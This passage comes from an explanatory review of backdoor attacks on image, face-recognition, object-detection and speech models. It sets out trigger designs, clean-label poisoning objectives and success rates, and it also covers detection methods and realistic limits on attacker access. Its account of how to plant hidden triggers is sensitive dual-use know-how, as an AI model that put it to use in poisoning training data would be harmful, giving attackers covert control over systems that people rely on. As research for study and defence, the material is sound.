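Their first networks also had high success rates, but apparently responded to tiny traces that the warping left in individual pixels rather than to the shape of the warp. When they searched for the smallest pattern that would make such a network label any image "airplane", they found only a few scattered dots. They therefore added correctly labelled training images with randomly disturbed versions of the warp. The resulting network correctly classified 93.55% of CIFAR-10 images with a random warp, and still gave the target label for images with the chosen warp. The added images keep the backdoor from becoming broader than the attacker intended, as do the mismatched triggers in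 the input-aware attack and the correctly labelled triggers in a source-specific attack.

To test how visible these triggers are, Nguyen and Tran explained each attack to 40 people and then asked them to judge whether images of road signs were genuine. Half of the images were genuine.

| Trigger | Altered images that people took for genuine |
|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% |
| Blend | 1.4% |
| Sinusoid | 2.7% |
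| Warp | 38.6% |

The warp was by far the hardest trigger to notice, but people still caught 61% of the warped images, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so "imperceptible" in the paper's title is too strong. But these people knew what to look for, and someone skimming 50,000 training images would probably catch fewer. The blends and sinusoids were much easier to notice, even though they are supposed to be faint. Their scores presumably depend heavily on the chosen strength.

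Any image can be written as a sum of waves, from broad gradients to fine detail. To add a frequency trigger, the attacker calculates the strength of each wave, changes a few, and converts the result back into pixels. The sinusoid that Barni and colleagues used is the simplest case because it changes a single wave, so their success rates on road signs are in effect results for a frequency trigger. Later attacks spread the change over selected bands of frequencies. Abbasi and colleagues relate this to the finding that many ordinary triggers leave telltale traces in the high frequencies, which a smoother trigger avoids.

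A colour filter changes each of a pixel's three values by a fixed rule, such as

*x*′ = *a*·*x* + *b*,

with a different *a* and *b* for red, green and blue. Raising red by 10% and lowering blue by 10% turns a grey pixel of (100, 100, 100) into (110, 100, 90). Abbasi and colleagues include overall coloration and realistic make-up among the styles that can act as triggers. A mild colour cast has an obvious drawback, though. Evening light and cheap cameras produce it too, so the clean data may contain many correctly labelled examples of the trigger, which weaken the backdoor.

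The survey also describes triggers that imitate reflections in glass, and triggers that appear only after software resizes the image. Someone inspecting the full-size originals would not see the second kind.

### Why correct labels make the attack harder

A picture of a ship labelled "bird" looks wrong however well the attacker hides the trigger. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that a defender can easily exploit this. They put 100 mislabelled images with a trigger into a training set of 50,000, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the training set by loss. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, which were plainly mislabelled.

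The obvious clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to images that really belong to the target class, hardly works. Even with 25% of the target class poisoned this way, the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

The toy spam filter from the previous section shows why. It scores an email with content *c* and trigger *b* as *w*·*c* + *v*·*b*, and before the attack (*w* = 4, *v* = 0) it already classifies legitimate emails confidently. If the attacker adds the trigger to one of them and leaves the label alone, the loss is already close to zero, so the email pushes *v* up by only 0.018, compared with 0.982 for a mislabelled spam email.

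If the attacker rewrites the email so that a person still finds it legitimate but the filter measures a lower *c*, the content no longer accounts for the label, and training has to raise *v* to compensate. The table shows how far *v* must rise, with *w* held at 4, before the filter gives the poisoned email the same confidence as an ordinary one.

| Content of the poisoned email, as the filter measures it | Value that *v* must reach | Probability of "legitimate" that spam with the trigger then gets |
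|---|---|---|
| *c* = +1 (ordinary legitimate email) | 0 | 0.018 |
| *c* = +0.5 | 2 | 0.119 |
| *c* = 0 (no information either way) | 4 | 0.500 |
| *c* = −0.5 (resembles spam) | 6 | 0.881 |

The backdoor becomes reliable only when the content of a poisoned training image points to a class other than its label, because the trigger must then outweigh the content during training, as it must during an attack.

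Turner and colleagues made images harder to learn in two ways, then added the trigger and kept the true label. One method used an image generator to shift each picture part of the way towards another class. The other changed the pixels slightly so that a separate network would misclassify the picture, as in an adversarial example. The adversarial version worked better. Their suggested explanation, which agrees with the table, is that the generated pictures tend to be blurry and lack clear features, while the adversarial ones contain features of a wrong class. They also tried random noise. A little usually helped the attack, but a lot made it ineffective, which the toy model does not predict. Perhaps with heavy noise the network learns to rely on the trigger only when the image has no other visible features.

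With the adversarial version, 75 poisoned images (1.5% of the target class, or 0.15% of the training set) were enough for a success rate above 50% on half of the classes. Clean accuracy did not noticeably change, except when all 5,000 images of the target class were poisoned. The network then relied on the trigger so completely that it no longer recognised the class without it.

They also checked directly whether the network was using the trigger. Throughout training, its loss was low on the poisoned images but high on the same images with the trigger removed, so it had not learned to recognise what was in those pictures.

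The trigger in these first tests was a plainly visible black-and-white pattern in one corner. A much fainter pattern required about 300 poisoned images. Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping images during training, made the single-corner trigger almost useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners fixed this, and augmentation then improved the attack. As with blends, the attacker could train with the faint pattern and attack with the bold one. Wherever the faint pattern worked more than 20% of the time, the bold one worked almost every time.

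### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

Someone can still detect a clean-label attack by noticing the same odd pattern in several images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, avoided this by hiding the trigger from the victim until the attack.

Their method relies on the fact that the last layer of a network receives only the features of an image. Suppose the attacker wants slot machines with a certain patch to be classified as terriers. Let *t* be a photograph of a terrier, *s̃* a photograph of a slot machine with the patch, and *f* the part of the network that computes the features. The attacker looks for an image *z* that makes

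‖*f*(*z*) − *f*(*s̃*)‖²

as small as possible, under the condition that no pixel value in *z* differs from *t* by more than 16 out of 255. To a person, *z* is a terrier, and its label is "terrier". In feature space, however, it lies close to the slot machines with the patch. When the victim trains the last layer, the boundary has to move so that this region falls on the terrier side, and a real slot machine with the patch will later land in the same region.

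The experiment used ten random pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The victim retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, using 800 clean images of each class and 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned images made up 11% of the target class and 6% of the whole training set. Accuracy on clean images was 98.2%, compared with 99.3% without poisoning. Accuracy on source images with the patch, which covered less than 2% of the picture, fell from 98.7% to 43.7%. With only two classes, every misclassified source image is assigned to the target class, so the attack success rate was about 56%. The same number of openly patched and mislabelled images was only slightly more effective, lowering accuracy on patched source images to 42.4%.

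With 20 classes in total, the attack succeeded 69% of the time when the trigger had to work on one chosen source class, but only 31% of the time when it had to work on any source class.

A more serious limitation is that *f* must stay roughly the same. When the victim retrained three layers instead of one, accuracy on images with the patch recovered from 50% to 65%. A victim who trains a network from scratch has no *f* yet when the attacker prepares the images, and *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) notes that the method fails in that case.

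Their own attack aims at the training steps instead of the features. Each image affects the model only through the nudge it gives the weights. Let *g*ₚ be the combined nudge from the poisoned images with their correct labels, and *g*ₐ the nudge that would come from openly patched source images with the target label. The attacker makes small changes to the poisoned images to minimise

1 − (*g*ₚ · *g*ₐ) / (‖*g*ₚ‖ ‖*g*ₐ‖),

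which is zero when both nudges point in the same direction. If they do, harmless-looking images move the weights much as a crude dirty-label attack would. The attacker does not know the victim's weights, so they compute the nudges on a network of their own and retrain it from time to time on the poisoned data. They also choose to poison those images that cause the largest nudges.

Souri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with networks trained from scratch, again changing no pixel value by more than 16.

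| Poisoned images | Share of the whole set | Share of the target class | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 1% | 24.7% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 2% | 49.8% |
| 250 | 0.5% | 5% | 72.5% |
| 500 | 1% | 10% | 85.3% |

At the highest rate, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.3% for a model trained on unpoisoned data. In these tests, the attacker's network had the same design as the victim's but different starting weights. The attack reportedly also works on ImageNet, and when the attacker does not know the victim's design.

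### The families compared

| Trigger | Visible to a person in the training images? | Needs wrong labels? | Same for all inputs? | Usable without digital editing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or pasted object | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes, as a sticker or a real object |
| Blend | Depends on α | Usually | Yes | No |
| Random block | Yes | Yes, as tested | No | Perhaps, as a printed block |
| Trigger generated for each image | Yes | Yes, as tested | No | No |
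| Sinusoid or ramp | Faintly | No | Yes | No |
| Warp | Barely | Yes, as tested | Yes | No |
| Colour filter | Depends on strength | Not necessarily | Yes | Perhaps, with coloured light |
| Corner pattern on hard-to-learn images | Faintly | No | Yes | Not as tested |
| Hidden patch | No | No | Yes | Perhaps, as a printed patch |

A warp trigger can survive being photographed, but someone has to warp the image on a computer first. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the attack still succeeded 96% of the time.

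No trigger family is best for the attacker in every column of the table. Abbasi and colleagues describe a persistent trade-off in which less visible triggers are often easier to destroy by heavy augmentation or by physical changes to the image.

### Beyond classifying single images

Researchers were still working on all these families in 2025. According to Abbasi and colleagues, image classification remains the most studied task, but attacks now cover several other tasks, where the attacker often wants something other than a wrong label.

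An object detection model locates and names the objects in a scene. A trigger can make it miss an object, label a car as a person, or report an object that is not there. Patches are still common triggers here. A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel. One attack changes the labels of a chosen kind of object while leaving the rest of the scene correct, and another places the trigger on a different part of the scene from the pixels it affects. Researchers have also attacked video models that recognise actions, using clean labels and a pattern that runs through the clip. They have also put backdoors into pretrained encoders, which convert images into features for other people's classifiers. Those classifiers can then inherit the backdoor.

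More recent work studies models that handle images and text together, and *Meta-Research on Backdoors* (2026) reviews 16 papers on them. Some triggers are still visual, but others are meaningful features of a scene, written instructions, or signals in one medium that affect the output in the other. One attack on a model that matches pictures with captions reportedly succeeded more than 90% of the time with less than 1% of the training pairs poisoned.

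These attacks are hard to rank by danger because 14 of the 16 papers used their own datasets and only a quarter justified their assumptions about what the attacker can do. The review also revisits the caption-matching attack, which some defences had seemed to stop. Most of the defences' apparent advantage disappeared when attack and defence were compared on the same data and prompts.

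## Do objects worn or placed in front of a camera work as triggers?

An attacker who uses a blend, a sinusoid or a warp as a trigger has to edit the image before the model receives it. Someone standing in front of a door camera can only change the scene, so they need a physical trigger, which is a real object such as a pair of glasses, a scarf or the Post-it note on the stop sign in the BadNets experiment.

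Several ordinary accessories have worked very well as triggers for face recognition. Results for objects elsewhere in a scene are much less consistent.

### What a physical trigger has to survive

A digital patch can have the same pixel values in every image, but a real object looks different in each photograph because the angle, lighting and distance vary. An object that covers 40 by 40 pixels at two metres covers about 20 by 20 at four metres, a quarter of the area.

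Blur mixes neighbouring pixels, which tends to weaken small triggers more than large ones. If it replaces each pixel with the average of the three-by-three block around it, a single white pixel (255) on a black background drops to 28, while the middle of a large white sticker stays at 255. Heavy compression also tends to weaken small triggers most, because it discards fine detail.

In *DETOUR*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how a trigger's size and position affect a backdoor attack on an object detector. They trained the detector with a 50-pixel-wide digital patch in the top left corner of the image. The attack succeeded 87% of the time when the patch was unchanged, about 70% when they enlarged it to 100 pixels, and less than 10% when they shrank it to 10. Position mattered even more. In a related test with patches 10 to 40 pixels wide, they trained with the patch in the corner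 and then tried it in 144 places across the image, where the attack succeeded about 4% of the time on average.

Face recognition systems are easier to attack because they usually find the face first, then crop and align it. A pair of glasses therefore ends up in roughly the same place and at roughly the same size in the cropped image, however far away the person stands.

### From five poisoned images to 57

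Chen and colleagues ran their attacks on about 600,000 video frames showing 1,283 people. They trained DeepID, a nine-layer face recognition network, from scratch. Without poisoning, its accuracy was 97.83%. They counted an identification only if the network gave it a probability above 0.85.

In the attack that needed the fewest poisoned images, the trigger was a single photograph of a face. The attacker made five copies with slight random noise, labelled them as somebody else and added them to the training set. In all ten runs, the network gave the attacker's label to the original photograph and to 20 new noisy copies. The noise changed each pixel value by at most 5 out of 255, so the 100% success rate was measured on nearly identical pictures. It is weak evidence that the network would misidentify the same person in front of a camera on another day.

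A blended pattern has to work on any face, and it needed more poisoned examples. The table gives attack success rates for two patterns, where α is the pattern's opacity.

| Pattern | α in training | α in the attack | 115 poisoned images | 577 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon cat | 0.02 | 0.1 | 37.26% | 92.96% |
| Cartoon cat | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00% | 99.89% |
| Random pixels | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.83% | 6.80% |
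| Random pixels | 0.2 | 0.2 | 53.74% | 75.02% |
| Random pixels | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43% | 99.97% |

Clean accuracy stayed above 97% in all these settings. The cartoon worked at a much lower opacity than the random pixels, but at equal opacity it is much easier for a person to see.

Glasses needed the fewest examples of any trigger meant to work on every face. With purple sunglasses pasted on at full opacity, 57 poisoned images gave a success rate of about 90%. Chen and colleagues then made the training images less conspicuous by lowering the opacity of the glasses to 0.2. At that opacity, 57 images were still enough for the sunglasses, but large black-framed reading glasses succeeded only 7.25% of the time. Reading glasses needed about ten times as many examples as sunglasses to work equally well. Chen and colleagues suggest sunglasses work better because they cover more of the area around the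 eyes.

Fifty-seven images are about 0.01% of the whole training set, but the average person in this dataset has only about 468 images, so 57 more would make up about 11% of the images labeled with that person's name. The share of the target class is probably more relevant, because training drew 90 images of every person in each round to keep the classes balanced. For an average target, about ten of those 90 would show the sunglasses.

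### Five people in front of a real camera

All of those triggers were digital. For a physical test, Chen and colleagues photographed five friends in real sunglasses and in real reading glasses, from five angles each time, for a total of 50 photographs. To test the attack on one person, they poisoned the training set with the 20 photographs of the other four people in the same glasses, plus up to 180 digitally edited images. They found that the attack needed both the real photographs and the edited images.

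With sunglasses as the trigger, the attack worked on every photograph of two of the five people after only 40 poisoned examples, half of them real photographs, but it still failed on some photographs of the other three after 200. Reading glasses worked less well, although after 80 poisoned examples the attack succeeded at least 20% of the time for each person.

Each of these rates comes from five photographs, so 20% means one angle worked. Chen and colleagues consider this a severe threat because an attacker needs only one good angle. Their view is reasonable if the door lets people try repeatedly, but five people are too few to estimate how often a stranger would succeed.

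They repeated the test on VGG-Face, a network other researchers had trained on clean faces, and retrained only its last layer. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to fool it on all five photographs of one person in reading glasses, whereas 200 had not been enough with DeepID. Pasted sunglasses were somewhat harder to use than with DeepID, needing 230 examples for a 93% success rate. Starting from a clean pretrained network is therefore not a dependable defence.

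### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020) ran a larger test in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. Of these, 535 were ordinary and 2,670 showed a volunteer with one of seven objects. They adapted pretrained face recognition networks to these ten people, using a training set in which a quarter of the photographs contained a trigger and were mislabelled. Each figure below is an average over all ten target labels.

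| Trigger | VGG16: attack success | VGG16: clean accuracy | DenseNet: attack success | DenseNet: clean accuracy | ResNet50: attack success | ResNet50: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 90% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% | 99% | 90% |
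| White tape | 98% | 98% | 81% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| Bandana | 98% | 100% | 98% | 94% | 99% | 100% |
| Earrings | 69% | 92% | 85% | 63% | 58% | 89% |

On VGG16, every object except the earrings worked almost perfectly as a trigger and lowered clean accuracy by at most two points. The other two networks identified 99% to 100% of faces correctly without a backdoor, but the stickers and tattoos lowered their clean accuracy by up to ten points, which a customer might well notice.

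The attacker in this experiment is unusually powerful. If 80% of the ordinary photographs went into training, as Wenger and colleagues describe, there were about 428 of them, or 43 per person. Poisoned photographs made up a quarter of the training set, so there would have been about 143 of them. All were labelled as the same person, so about 77% of that person's training photographs would have been poisoned, compared with about 11% in Chen and colleagues' sunglasses attack.

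Models without a backdoor scored about 10%, so the success rates also appear to include photographs of the target person. Leaving those photographs out would make little difference to the rates for the strong triggers, and would lower the rate for earrings on VGG16 from 69% to about 66%.

Wenger and colleagues tested the attack under common camera problems by blurring the test photographs, compressing them and adding noise. The larger objects, sunglasses and a bandana, still worked as triggers even when the network began to misidentify faces without a trigger. With some of the smaller objects, attack success fell along with accuracy on clean images. They also filmed volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting, and the attack worked on 95% of the face images extracted from the video.

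### Why earrings failed

The earrings were about as large as the tattoos, so size could not explain why the earrings failed. Wenger and colleagues suspected the cause was their location at the edge of the face. They digitally moved the earrings to the middle of the face, and the bandana and sunglasses down to the neck, and retrained VGG16 each time.

| Object | Attack success on the face | Attack success off the face | Clean accuracy on the face | Clean accuracy off the face |
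|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earrings | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Bandana | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Sunglasses | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |

Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's decisions showed that it relied on the middle of the face, even after training with earrings. Wenger and colleagues retrained only the last two layers of a network that had already learned to recognise people, so the earlier layers may have passed on little information about anything beside the face.

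If the network can't easily detect the object, Wenger and colleagues believe that it reduces its loss on the poisoned photographs by associating facial features in them with the target label. It would then misidentify ordinary people with similar features as the target, which would explain the drop in clean accuracy. This would also explain why sunglasses at the neck had a 100% success rate on DenseNet while clean accuracy was only 82%. A high attack success rate therefore isn't enough to show that a trigger works well.

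### Poisoning fewer people, and pasting the object on

An attacker who contributes to a training set rarely has photographs of everyone in it, so Wenger and colleagues combined photographs of their ten volunteers with photographs of 65 public figures from an existing dataset. The attacker controlled only the volunteers' photographs, a quarter of which showed the trigger and were labeled with the name of one of the public figures. The sunglasses, bandana and both tattoos still worked 97% to 100% of the time, but the stickers worked 85% of the time and the white tape 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, the success rates for the sunglasses and bandana stayed above 95%.

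Wenger and colleagues also tried to avoid photographing triggers by pasting pictures of sunglasses and a bandana onto ordinary photographs. They trained on these and tested with people wearing the real objects, which worked about as well as the pasted ones. Chen and colleagues had needed some real photographs as well as pasted ones, and later results on pasted triggers are worse, so whether pasted triggers are enough seems to depend on the circumstances. Wenger and colleagues had an advantage because they could poison up to 40% of the training set.

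### Triggers that go off by accident

People may activate a backdoor by accident if its trigger is a common object like sunglasses rather than a pattern of random pixels. Wenger and colleagues photographed their volunteers with 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves and masks. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time. They activated the sunglasses backdoor less often, 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it.

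The backdoor was selective because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, so the network had to learn that glasses in general did not indicate the target. When Wenger and colleagues removed those three people from the data and retrained the network, all 15 other pairs of sunglasses activated the backdoor every time.

Chen and colleagues found that the wrong glasses never activated the backdoor. The 1,283 people in their dataset presumably included many who wore glasses, which would have had the same effect.

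When Wenger and colleagues added correctly labelled photographs of five other bandanas, the accidental activations became much rarer but did not stop. This remedy requires the attacker to supply still more training data. The attacker also has to find an object unusual enough not to be confused with others but ordinary enough to wear past a guard.

### Real triggers with correct labels

The physical attacks so far all relied on wrong labels. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) reported a clean-label attack that also worked in the physical world, but its trigger was a conspicuous, specially designed patch.

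*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) uses natural objects as triggers instead. As in Souri and colleagues' attack, the attacker slightly alters some of the target's training photographs so that training on them resembles training on mislabelled photographs containing the trigger. The trigger itself never appears in the training set. The attack is source-specific, meaning that the trigger is meant to work only for a chosen person. A particular employee might put on sunglasses to be identified as the chief executive.

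They tested this on two datasets. One had 12,675 ordinary photographs of 100 people and 9,790 photographs of ten volunteers with seven accessories. The other had 14,081 ordinary photographs of 46 animal species, and 1,406 of cats with a tennis ball, a phone or a book. They poisoned 10% of the target class, which was 26 to 30 images, or less than 0.3% of the whole set. No pixel value changed by more than 16 out of 255. These are the success rates when the victim retrained the entire network:

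| Trigger | Wrong labels, object pasted on | Wrong labels, real photographs | Correct labels, best overall version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 17.3% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fake beard | 59.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Tennis ball | 26.6% | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Phone | 1.2% | 56.4% | 61.5% |

The first column gives the later evidence against pasted triggers. With only about 30 poisoned images, pasted triggers transferred poorly to real objects. Pasted sunglasses did much better, at 72.7%, when the victim retrained only the last layer. The number of examples and the amount of retraining may therefore explain much of the disagreement with Wenger and colleagues.

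Dao and colleagues conclude that their attack can outperform one that uses wrong labels. For the two animal triggers in the table, the advantage is about as large as the variation between their three runs, so it may be due to chance. The advantage is clearer when the victim retrains only the last layer. Their attack then reaches 95.1% with the tennis ball and 87.1% with the phone, compared with 89.9% and 77.9% for the attack with wrong labels.

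The success rates may be somewhat too high, because the test used all the trigger photographs, including the half that the attacker had used to prepare the poisoned images. The study also tested each trigger on only one randomly chosen pair of classes. An earlier version of the work, *Towards Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in the Physical World* (Dao, Le and colleagues, 2024), used five pairs and found large differences between them. With 10% of the target class poisoned and pixel changes of at most 8, the sunglasses attack succeeded 98% of the time for one pair of people and never for another. At the higher limit of 16, it worked for all five pairs of people, but the tennis ball attack's success rate ranged from 10% to 36%. The earlier version also describes accidental activation by other objects and other people as a key limitation.

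The most important limit is that the attacker has to know the victim's network design. Images prepared on ResNet18 succeeded 81.5% of the time against another ResNet18, but less than 1% against three other designs. Preparing the images on all four designs at once raised success to between 87% and 94% on three of them and to 37% on the fourth. Each victim's design was among those four, so this helps an attacker who can guess a short list of designs, but it's unclear how well the attack works on a design outside the list.

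### Objects in a wider scene

The results for faces and animals in the table differ because sunglasses sit in the same place on every face, while a tennis ball can be anywhere in the picture and at any size. Object detectors have the same problem with varying position and size.

Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, conclude that poisoned data alone is unreliable for backdooring detectors, even with a much higher poisoning rate. They also show that the usual success rate can be misleading. In one test, an earlier attack made a detector report the target class for 99.45% of objects with a trigger, but for 75.94% of them the detector still reported the true class as well. Their own attack lowered that 75.94% to 2.78% and carried over better to real traffic signs, but it requires adding a term to the training loss, which someone who only contributes data can't do.

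Liu and colleagues also assume a malicious trainer. They photographed a mug from many angles and pasted the photos into training images at varying sizes and positions, so that the detector would learn to respond to the mug wherever it appeared. This requires poisoning between 30% and 70% of the training set, depending on the attacker's goal.

Some attacks on detectors do work on video. *CIS-BA* (2025), whose trigger depends on how objects in the scene interact, reports success rates close to 100% in four videos under varied conditions, and a drop of only 5% in two more with extreme angles and longer distances.

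### Identifying the trigger accessory

A defender who suspects that a face recognition model has a backdoor could try on one accessory after another. This search is more manageable than a search for an arbitrary pattern, because a person can wear only a limited number of things without attracting attention. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) introduces a faster method that needs the model and some clean photographs, but no poisoned ones.

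The first step looks for a pattern *v* that makes the model *f* assign clean photographs *x* to a suspected target *t*. It minimises the average over those photographs of

loss(*f*(*x* + *v*), *t*) + λ₁·TV(*v*) + λ₂·‖*v*‖₁.

The first term is small when the pattern works. TV(*v*) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which favours smooth shapes, and ‖*v*‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the changes, which keeps the pattern small. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of these two terms.

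The result is usually a coloured smudge that nobody could wear, so the second step compares it with pictures of 50 real accessories and finds the position and size at which each accessory matches it best. It then pastes each accessory onto test photographs at that position and size, and ranks the accessories by how often the model classifies the photographs as the target.

Raj and colleagues backdoored 50 DeepID models, each with a different hat, mask, bow tie, fake moustache or pair of sunglasses as the trigger. Their method for identifying the trigger listed an accessory of the right type and colour among its top five candidates for 74% of the models, while a simple search that tried every accessory in many positions did so for 56%. With 101 irrelevant objects added to the collection, the method succeeded for 68% and the simple search for 38%. When the trigger was a combination of two objects,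 such as a red hat and a blue bow tie, the method identified it in only 20% of cases and the simple search never did.

The method is less useful for deciding whether a model has a backdoor. At one setting, it flagged 94% of backdoored models but also half of the clean ones. Raj and colleagues plausibly interpret these false alarms as accidental backdoors, but a customer would still have to reject or investigate the flagged models. The researchers also pasted all their triggers on digitally, so the results may not carry over to models trained on photographs of real accessories.

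### How realistic is the required access?

| Attack | Poisoned share of the whole set | Poisoned share of the target class | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, pasted sunglasses | About 0.01% | About 11% | Control over the labels of the added images |
| Wenger and colleagues, main experiment | 25% | About 77% | Control over labels, and photographs of people in the training set wearing the object |
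| Dao and colleagues, correct labels | 0.23% to 0.29% | 10% | The target's training photographs, trigger photographs of the source person, and the network's design |

*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that manipulate the training data "far from feasible" because attackers often know nothing about the system. It adds that they have no authority to change a pretrained model's training data. *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification* (2021) likewise notes that most backdoor attacks on face recognition assume the attacker has some knowledge of the model and some control over it.

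The first objection does not apply to Chen and colleagues' attack, which needs no such knowledge. The second is harder to answer. An employer who buys a trained face recognition model and only stores a reference photograph of each employee does no training, so an employee there has no training set to poison. The attacker would have to poison the vendor's training data, which may not include the person they want to impersonate.

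The attack is most plausible where an organisation trains a classifier on its own staff and the attacker is an insider, as Chen and colleagues imagined. An insider who collects the data would also have the photographs of the target needed for a clean-label attack, but might not know the network's design. A crowdworker who supplies photographs of a few people is closer to Wenger and colleagues' test with ten of 75 classes, if the worker can also choose the labels.

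## How are speech systems backdoored?

The trigger for a speech system can be a click, a tone too high for people to hear, or a change in the speech itself. A microphone can pick up a trigger played anywhere nearby, whereas a visual trigger has to be in the camera's view.

Researchers have attacked three kinds of speech system. Command recognition assigns a short clip to one of a fixed list of words, such as "on" and "off". Transcription writes out what someone says. Speaker recognition either picks the speaker from a list (identification) or checks whether a voice belongs to the claimed speaker (verification).

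### From sound to numbers

A computer stores sound as a waveform, a list of air pressure measurements. The number of measurements per second is the sampling rate, and a recording can represent only frequencies below half that rate. Speech software commonly uses 16,000 measurements per second (16 kHz), which preserves frequencies up to 8 kHz.

Many speech models take as input a spectrogram computed from the waveform, rather than the waveform itself. A spectrogram is a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each frequency and moment. *Can You Hear It?* (Koffas, Conti and colleagues, 2021) divides a one-second clip into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, and measures the energy in 40 frequency bands for each window. The result resembles a small image with 98 columns. A steady tone appears as a horizontal line and a click as a vertical one, so a network can learn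 either much as it learns a white square in a photograph.

### Added sounds

In *SpeechGuard*, first presented in 2024, Xin and Lv (2026) tested three added sounds as triggers on models that recognise ten spoken commands or ten spoken digits. The sounds were random noise, an everyday noise such as a whistle, and a 6 kHz tone. They poisoned 247 recordings, or 1% of the training set, which would be about 9% of the target class if the classes were equally common. The attack success rate was at least 99.5% in every case, and clean accuracy fell by no more than two percentage points. *Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) extended everyday-sound triggers to Whisper, OpenAI's transcription model.

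An attacker who plays a sound while somebody is talking can't easily control where in the recording it will fall. In *Audio-domain position-independent backdoor attack via unnoticeable triggers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2022) designed triggers shorter than a second that work at any position. The triggers imitate sounds such as birdsong and footsteps. On average, they succeeded over 99% of the time against command recognition and speaker recognition, both when edited into recordings and when played over the air. But in *STEP*, a paper on detecting audio backdoors, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) class this as an attack that requires control over training, so it is weak evidence of what someone who only contributes data could do.

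### Tones that people cannot hear

Koffas and colleagues used a trigger tone of 21 kHz, which is above the range of human hearing. A recording needs a sampling rate above 42 kHz to contain it, so they converted their 16 kHz training clips to 44.1 kHz. Some public transcription services accept such rates, but a system that records at 16 kHz discards the trigger before the audio reaches the model.

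At the higher rate, the attack needed few poisoned clips. With a list of 30 words, 20 clips were enough for tones of a quarter of a second or longer to work well on one of the two convolutional networks. With 80 clips, or 0.21% of the training set and roughly 6% of the target class, much shorter tones also worked. A third network, which uses an attention layer to give some moments in a clip more weight than others, was harder to backdoor.

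Splitting a short tone into five pieces spread over the clip often made it more effective, because the pieces overlap with more of the 98 windows. A single 20-millisecond tone overlaps with four or five windows, while five four-millisecond tones overlap with 10 to 15.

The attack was less successful when Koffas and colleagues tested it on a real phone, playing the tone to an app with a backdoored model. Laptop speakers worked well only right next to the phone, while home cinema speakers activated the backdoor over 80% of the time from up to a metre away. Both worked reliably only in silence, because ordinary speech drowned out the tone. An attacker with this equipment could therefore insert a command when nobody was talking, but could not reliably change a command that somebody was speaking.

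Xin and Lv call their 6 kHz trigger tone "ultrasonic", although most people can hear it. Their result shows that a high tone can be an effective trigger, but not that an inaudible one works at ordinary sampling rates.

A trigger can also go unnoticed because it is faint. In *Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram*, Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2024) kept the trigger at less than half the power of the background noise. They report success rates above 98.2% for edited recordings and 81.0% in physical tests.

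### Changing the speech itself

Like the functional triggers for images, some audio triggers transform the whole input. *Speed Master* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the speed of a recording to make a speaker identification model mistake one person for another. One method plays the recording at 0.8 times its normal speed, so a four-second sentence lasts five seconds and a voice at 200 Hz drops to 160 Hz. The other changes the tempo, which also stretches the sentence to five seconds but keeps the pitch at 200 Hz by rearranging short overlapping pieces of the waveform.

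The speed and tempo versions of the attack both succeeded between 98.7% and 99.6% of the time on two networks and two datasets, and they lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points. The speed change required poisoning 0.6% of the whole training set, and the tempo change required 2%.

Even these low rates can make up most of one speaker's recordings, because the datasets contain many speakers. Ye and colleagues used target labels numbered as high as 800, so the average speaker supplied at most about 0.125% of the recordings. If the target was an average speaker, more than 80% of the recordings under that label were poisoned, even at the 0.6% rate. Someone might notice the attack just by counting the recordings per speaker.

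Ye and colleagues built a backdoor that is triggered by a change in a recording's tempo. They added simulated echoes and noise during training so that the trigger would still work when played aloud. In a conference room, they played 100 recordings with a changed tempo through a loudspeaker and recorded them again, and 90 of the 100 activated the backdoor. The test used altered recordings, so it does not show that a person could activate the backdoor by talking slowly. They also found that the method performs poorly when the poisoned examples keep their correct labels.

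Wang and colleagues reproduced other attacks of this kind, poisoning 20% of the training examples. A trigger that imitates the echo of a particular room succeeded 97.9% of the time, and a change in the emotional tone of the voice succeeded every time.

### Why speaker verification is harder to attack

Voice verification poses the same problem for an attacker as a face recognition system that only stores a reference photograph of each employee. A bank buys or trains a network *f* that computes a recording's features, and then enrols each new customer by averaging the features of a few recordings:

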